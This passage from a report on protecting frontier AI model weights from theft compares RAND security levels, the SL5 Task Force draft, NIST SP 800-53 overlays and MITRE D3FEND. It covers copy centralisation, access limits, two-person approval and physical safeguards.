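RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet reach SL5. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of the requirements for reaching it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that wants AI developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They plan for an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

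The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. The weights sit in "weight enclaves" inside a network with no outside connection, and only tested and signed code can run there. Each enclave has to fit in one facility. If a transfer exceeds the enclave's bandwidth limit, someone has to carry the data on encrypted drives. This could make it impossible to train one model across several sites, which Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question.

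The physical rules are much more exact than anything in D3FEND. Server racks that process the most sensitive models must weaken electromagnetic emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power, so that nobody can read data from the emissions at a distance. Two authorized people must be present at all times in the protected area, which normally has no windows.

*Securing AI Model Weights* covers theft but not tampering. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends voluntary NIST standards for preventing tampering, with tiers matched to SL4 and SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach SL5, the top level.

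*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's approach to the ideas behind a model, such as a better training method, and identifies 44 ways to steal them. An insight may be spread over code, documents and people's memories, and the paper notes that it generally can't be isolated "as a single digital artifact". This is a basic problem for D3FEND, whose inference rule needs an artifact. The catalogue can help protect a code repository, but not a conversation in which an engineer explains the key idea. The paper recommends dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it.

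#### Developers' published frameworks

Frontier developers publish frameworks that commit them to stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. RAND designed its levels partly for these frameworks, which in 2024 lacked concrete plans for security measures. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework use the levels to state how much security a model should have at each capability threshold.

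A level suits a public promise because it identifies the attacker without revealing the design. D3FEND's technique names are more specific than such a promise needs. They fit better in internal design documents and supplier contracts, where a company has to state exactly how a product should work.

### One test: a state-backed group after the weights

Suppose a state-backed group wants to copy a developer's newest model. It has money and patience, and it can break into the network, recruit an employee or send someone into the data center.

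The table collects the main advice. In its middle column, SL1 to SL4 are RAND's levels, "SL5 draft" is the Task Force's standard, and "overlay" is NIST's outline. Control numbers such as SC-28 come from SAFE-AI's entry on model exposure, and AML numbers come from ATLAS. The verdicts on D3FEND are based on its scope and the entries discussed earlier, so a new D3FEND release could change them.

| Advice | Where it appears | D3FEND |
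|---|---|---|
| Encrypt stored weights | AML.M0012, SC-28, overlay, SL1 | More detail: File Encryption |
| Plant traps for intruders | SL3 | More detail: Decoy File, Decoy User Credential |
| Give each account few permissions | AC-6, overlay, SL1 | Other name: User Account Permissions |
| Run only approved software near the weights | CM-7, SL4, SL5 draft | Other name: Executable Allowlisting |
| Record and review access to the weights | AU-2, overlay, SL2 | Other name: Resource Access Pattern Analysis |
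| Protect the weights while in use | SC-39, overlay, SL4 | Other name, in part: Hardware-based Process Isolation |
| Cap the data that can leave | SL4, SL5 draft | Lacks the cap |
| Keep few copies | SL2 | Lacks |
| Let few people reach the weights | SL3 | Lacks |
| Require two people to approve sensitive actions | SL3, SL5 draft | Lacks |
| Vet and monitor staff | SL3, SL4, SL5 draft | Lacks |
| Guard the building | SL2, SL5 draft | Lacks, apart from equipment cases |

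Half of the advice has a match in D3FEND, and that half is all about software and accounts. The other half is mostly about people, buildings and how the company organises its work. Those measures are also the most likely to slow researchers down, so management as well as engineers need to decide on them.

ATLAS adds little here because its newer mitigations mainly concern AI agents. Some would matter if the company lets an agent read the checkpoint store. MITRE suggests having several people, possibly from different organisations, approve high-consequence actions by agents.

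#### Fewer copies

Centralising the weights means keeping them on a small number of controlled systems. RAND calls this critical at SL2, because monitoring and access limits only work if the company knows where every copy is. A thief will look for the least protected copy, so strong security around the others won't help.

Forgotten copies are common. In a case that ATLAS records, researchers at Trend Micro, a security company, found more than 8,000 misconfigured private container registries exposed to the internet. Container images in these registries held over 1,000 different AI models that anyone could download without logging in. Outsiders could also write to about 70 percent of the registries.

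D3FEND can help a team find copies through Asset Inventory, but its rule then recommends the same file defenses for each one. A company that kept 20 copies and followed all of that advice could still be worse off than one that had deleted 17 of its 20.

#### Fewer people

Suppose that an attacker has a 0.1 percent chance each year of recruiting or hacking any one person with access, independently of the others. With $n$ people, and $p = 0.001$, the chance of getting at least one is

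$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If two people must approve each export of the weights, the attacker needs at least two of them.

| People with access | One is enough | Two must approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 30 | 3% | 0.04% |

The real chances aren't independent, because one flaw in the company's laptops could expose everyone at once. Still, cutting the number of people helps much more than most technical measures could, and adding a second approval helps even more.

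RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should be able to read a model's full weights file. Some insisted on a limit in the low tens, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary, unworkable or not worthwhile. As a compromise, RAND suggests a restricted interface that lets researchers run experiments on a model but not copy it. Automated jobs and AI agents should also count towards the limit if they can read the whole file.

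D3FEND's User Account Permissions describes how to restrict an account, but the query returns the same result whether 30 people or 1,000 have access.

#### Physical security

RAND's list relies on cloud providers' data centers at SL1, adds routine sweeps for hidden devices at SL3, and bans devices near the weights at SL4. At SL5 it requires supervision for everyone who enters.

The lists built on SP 800-53 are weaker on physical security. None of the 15 controls that Kressel and colleagues give for model exposure is physical. NIST's outline proposes two, for voltage and for environmental alarms, on the assumption that the company already controls who enters the building, as the moderate set of controls requires. That assumption is reasonable for an office system, but it doesn't account for an intruder with a state's resources.

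Guards and walls don't act on digital artifacts, so they fall outside D3FEND's original scope. Its closest techniques are Physical Enclosure Hardening, from the extension for factories, and Credential Revocation, which would cover cancelling a lost access badge.

### The bridge through NIST SP 800-53

SAFE-AI, NIST's overlays, the SL5 draft and MITRE's table of D3FEND techniques refer to the same catalogue, so a developer can use control numbers to move between them. For example, SC-28 (Protection of Information at Rest) in SAFE-AI leads to File Encryption in D3FEND, which covers keys and types of encryption.

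Mapping a technique to a control is fairly safe, but mapping a control back to a technique is harder because one control covers many techniques and different lists use the same number for different controls.

**IA-3, Device Identification and Authentication**, requires devices to prove their identity before they connect. In an office, that could mean checking a laptop before it joins the wireless network. Thiergart and colleagues apply it to AI accelerators, which must pass attestation before they receive sensitive data. A company could pass an IA-3 audit by authenticating its laptops but not its accelerators.

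The advice in NIST's outline on **SC-7(10), Prevent Exfiltration**, is mostly about attackers who extract training data or details of a model by using it, though the control's name suggests it is for stolen weights. The outline applies the control only to deployment and maintenance, on the assumption that exfiltration may do less harm during development and training. That assumption is wrong for a frontier developer, whose most valuable checkpoint may exist for months before any customer can use it. If the developer writes Outbound Traffic Filtering next to the control number, an auditor can at least see which kind of exfiltration it means.

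For **AC-6, Least Privilege**, the overlay is more useful than D3FEND. SAFE-AI lists the control under all four elements of the system. NIST's outline recommends giving training pipelines, inference services and monitoring agents separate identities, and limiting each service account to particular datasets, models and computing resources. This would fix the shared service account in the previous section's example. D3FEND's User Account Permissions describes the same idea much more generally.

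Some measures are not mapped to SP 800-53. Thiergart and colleagues state that their rules for constructing buildings have no direct equivalent there, so they take them from US government standards for rooms that hold intelligence material. RAND's summary of the levels lists its measures without SP 800-53 numbers, so someone has to match them by hand.

A control number paired with a D3FEND technique still needs a value before it can be tested, such as a bandwidth limit or the number of people with access. The company has to supply that value. Overlays already have a place for such values because SP 800-53 leaves blanks in many controls, and the SL5 draft fills in some of them.

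### Is D3FEND worth adding?

D3FEND could make the other lists easier to check by providing a shared vocabulary. RAND asks for "effective honeypots" at SL3. One company might respond by planting a fake checkpoint and another by planting a fake access key, and D3FEND has separate names for these. A buyer could use the names to compare products, and an auditor could test whether the named mechanism exists.

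D3FEND's artifacts could also help with RAND's demand for independent layers of security. Suppose a company counts encryption and file permissions as two layers, but the same job identity can both read the file and use the key. Anyone who steals that identity gets through both, so they count as only one layer. In MITRE's CAD tool, a team could draw which credential each defense depends on and look for credentials that more than one defense shares. The team would have to enter those dependencies itself, since D3FEND's basic rule doesn't check for them.

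D3FEND can also suggest safeguards that another list leaves out. SAFE-AI's 15 controls for model exposure include none from the catalogue's identification and authentication family, which covers replacing stolen keys. The D3FEND query on service account credentials returned Credential Revocation and Authentication Cache Invalidation, and a team would need both within minutes of discovering a theft.

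The argument against using D3FEND is that it adds work to decisions a company can make without it. A team that followed RAND's recommendations would already encrypt its weights, restrict accounts and set traps. D3FEND doesn't address how many copies of the weights to keep or how many people to trust with them, and those choices probably affect the risk of theft more than the exact type of file defense does.

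The translation also takes time. If each of SAFE-AI's 100 controls matched three D3FEND techniques, and checking each match took an engineer ten minutes, the work would take 50 hours. The engineer would also have to repeat part of it after each new release of the ontology. A small company would do better to use that time to find old copies of its model weights.

A frontier developer has the time to translate every control into D3FEND terms, but doing so makes little sense. RAND's security levels are better for choosing safeguards, and D3FEND is most useful afterwards, for controls that a supplier or auditor could misread. At half an hour each, translating the 15 controls for model exposure would take 7.5 hours.
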